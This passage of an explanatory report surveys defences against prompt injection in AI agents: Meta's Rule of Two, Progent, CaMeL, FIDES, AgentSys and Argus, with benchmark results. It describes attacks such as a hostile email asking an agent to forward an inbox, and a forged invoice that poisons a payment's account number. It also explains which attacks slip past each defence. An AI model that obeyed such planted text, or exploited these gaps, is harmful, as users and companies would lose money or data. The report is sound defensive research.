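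Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. The rule therefore also covers a redirected payment, which can happen without any private data leaving.

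Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it constructed. A research assistant has A and C, so it uses a browser with none of the user's logged-in sessions. A coding agent inside a company has B and C, so its developers filter what it reads by author. An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for instance by browsing the web first, then losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

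The October payment needs all three properties. Accepting email only from known senders would remove property A, but the assistant would miss the first invoice from a new supplier. A criminal who had taken over a known supplier's account could also still email the assistant. Asking the user to approve the payment would satisfy the rule, but Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve unsafe actions even when they can see the exact arguments. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples and gives no test results.

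### Progent's rules for tool calls

A more detailed approach is to write rules for each task and have software enforce them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so it can carry on with the task.

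A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Before adopting a change, Progent uses a solver, a program that can compare sets of logical conditions, to test whether:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A(P) is the set of tool calls the current rules allow, and A(P′) is the set the proposed rules would allow. If every call in A(P′) is also in A(P), Progent adopts the new rules automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Planted text may influence the model that writes the rules, but it can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

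In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. This widens the rules and needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically narrows the rules to allow messages only to that name.
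4. A hostile email asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% of the time on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents. Progent reduced these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change that loosened the rules in these tests, so the low rates came from the rules the model wrote and not from the approval requirement. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every later change that loosened them, the rate fell to 0%, and only 6% of the changes needed review.

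Wen and colleagues got a weaker result when they tested Progent on AgentDojo with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with attack success falling from 30.66% to 7.17% and almost no loss of benign utility. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax those rules. The solver can identify a change that widens the rules, but somebody still has to decide whether the task needs it.

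### When a task needs the permission an attacker wants

The main objection to least privilege is that a task may require the permission an attacker abuses. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't defend against attacks that stay within the minimum permissions the user's task needs. Changing the account number in the October payment can be such an attack, because the assistant must be able to make a payment and the solver checks only whether the rules have widened, not whether they name the right account. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Progent barely reduced attacks on values in calls the task needed.

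Least privilege still limits the loss. An assistant that can make only one payment of up to £500 can't send an attacker more than that, even if the attacker chooses the recipient. OpenAI suggests comparing agents by the most serious action each could complete before another independent decision. A company could use this to decide which payments need approval, but it would still have to accept some risk on payments made without it.

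An agent can also leak private data through a permission it needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent in a sandbox that allows email can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Systems that control data flow address this by checking where the data in a call came from and where it may go, as well as whether the agent may use the tool.

### How CaMeL follows each value

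Google DeepMind's 2025 system CaMeL uses two language models and keeps the one that plans the work away from untrusted text. Willison (2023) proposed an earlier two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

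TechSpot describes how CaMeL works. For the October payment, the steps would be:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The plan says to find the invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account number and make the payment. The privileged model never sees the email itself.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the name and amount. It has no tools, so an attacker who fools it still can't make it act.
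3. A program called an interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from.
4. Before a sensitive call, the interpreter checks those origins. If a value came from an untrusted source, it can block the call or ask the user.

Text in the email can't add a second payment because the plan comes only from the user's request. If the plan took the account number from the email, the interpreter would mark the number as untrusted. The quarantined model could still extract the wrong amount, so the protection depends on which values the policy requires to come from a trusted source.

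Wen and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. However, the agent completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% without a defence, and used more than seven times as many tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CaMeL also stopped nearly all the parameter poisoning, but the agent again completed far fewer tasks.

Some of this drawback comes from requiring a fixed plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts a similar trade-off, saying that its designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a different concern about CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python to write its plans. Features of Python make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data will go, so the paper recommends a language designed for security.

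### The labels in FIDES

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks data, but lets the model choose each step as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which shows whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the first document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the second, only Ben and Carla may read the summary.

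Before a tool call runs, FIDES can apply two policies:

- Only trusted data may lead to a consequential action, such as a payment.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it, so R ⊆ S, where S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of people who would receive the data.

The second policy would keep the user's bank balance out of the payment's message field, because the supplier is not in S. It would limit what the agent could disclose, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from influencing the agent.

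The first policy would block much legitimate work if applied to an ordinary agent. Once the agent had read a stranger's email, its whole context would count as untrusted and it could no longer make a payment. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable, which is a named container. The main model receives only the name and can pass the contents to another tool without them entering its context.

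The main model can get information about the email from an isolated model that answers only in a restricted format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Such answers leave little room for an instruction. For the October payment, the isolated model could select the supplier from the company's own list, and the agent could then take the account number from that supplier's trusted record. A hostile email might still cause the isolated model to select the wrong supplier, but couldn't introduce a new account number.

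### What data-flow control costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first four rows show the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present, and the last row shows how many attacks succeeded in separate tests:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
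| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks even with an ordinary agent, and without them 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES. The variables in FIDES mainly recovered some of the lost work.

Many of the banking tasks failed by design because they asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks payments influenced by untrusted files. A better model can't complete those tasks unless somebody changes the labels or the policy. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and these should become rarer as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

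The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues inspected the attack successes AgentDojo counted and removed a few, such as cases where the policies had in fact blocked the call or allowed the action. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks exactly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack would come from.

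More importantly for parameter poisoning, the policies in this test did not check tool arguments. An agent with a trusted reason to make a payment could therefore send it to an account number from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. Such a policy would block more legitimate work, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice.

### Isolating what each tool returns

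AgentSys, the design by Wen and colleagues, reduces task completion much less. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's full output and returns only those fields. The rest of the output, including most planted instructions, never enters the main agent's context.

The worker can call other tools to find missing information. If one of those calls could change something or send data, another language model first checks it against the user's request. This validator doesn't see tool output. If it rejects the call, AgentSys removes text that looks like an instruction from the tool output and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed number of times.

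On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.66% to 0.78%. Benign utility was 64.36%, slightly higher than the 63.54% without a defence. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the shorter context, which helps the main agent focus on the task. Isolation without the validator or cleaning let 2.19% of attacks succeed and reduced benign utility to 56.10%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

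An automated attacker that refined its text after each failure raised the attack success rate to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking setting. The main remaining weakness is the fields that workers return, because a text field can still contain text the attacker wrote.

AgentSys also doesn't check a source's authority, so a worker can still return an attacker's account number. Its validator checks only calls that workers make, so it would not examine a payment made by the main agent. AgentSys is therefore much better suited to stopping a planted instruction than a forged invoice.

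### Enforcing limits below the agent

An agent that can run commands on a computer may find ways around limits on its tools. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, regardless of the wording that led the agent to run them.

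Their system, Argus, runs on Linux and needs no changes to the agent's code. It works as follows:

1. Argus captures the user's request. A language model lists the files and websites that the request names and what the agent may do with each. Argus discards any that don't appear in the user's own words.
2. It holds risky operations before they take effect, including network connections and changes to files outside the agent's working folder.
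3. If neither the request nor the company's own settings allow an operation, another language model judges whether it fits the task.
4. If the operation doesn't fit, Argus ends only the process responsible, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. After ten such interventions, it ends the whole session.

Argus also marks any process that reads sensitive data, such as a stored password, and the mark spreads to other processes and files that receive data from it. This lets Argus connect an attack's steps even if one command reads a password and another sends it out.

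The researchers built a benchmark called ORBIT, in which agents run real commands in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once:

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms in harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
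| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 is probably too favourable, because it appears to include a group of attacks that the other averages leave out. Without that group, the figure calculated from the results for each type of attack is 44.1%.

Argus did best when an attack required unusual behaviour. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attempt to run the attacker's commands, but 80% of attacks that used search results to redirect data succeeded. Searching and opening web pages are normal parts of many tasks, so Argus had less unusual behaviour to detect in these attacks.

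Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that work entirely through authorised operations, such as writing false information to a file the user asked the agent to edit. The poisoned October payment would also use an authorised operation. Argus controls which destinations an agent can contact, but the genuine and poisoned payments would both go to the same payment service, so this control would not distinguish them.

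They also tested CaMeL on ORBIT with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped attacks in 54.8% of scenarios and completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 61.1% and 98.2% for Argus. CaMeL was less secure here than on AgentDojo, but the benchmarks are very different. The researchers designed ORBIT for defences that monitor the operating system, and one group of its attacks puts the hostile instruction in the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

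### What vendors provide by default

The defaults vendors have announced, such as Anthropic's auto mode and Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses, mostly concern approvals and outbound destinations. Neither auto mode nor the Salesforce list traces where a tool call's argument, such as an account number, came from.

OpenAI's guide says that even when a provider runs the agent platform, the company using it remains responsible for deciding which data and applications the agent can reach, what authority it has and when it needs approval. The guide recommends that these companies use short-lived credentials and task-specific permissions, so they can't assume an agent already has them.
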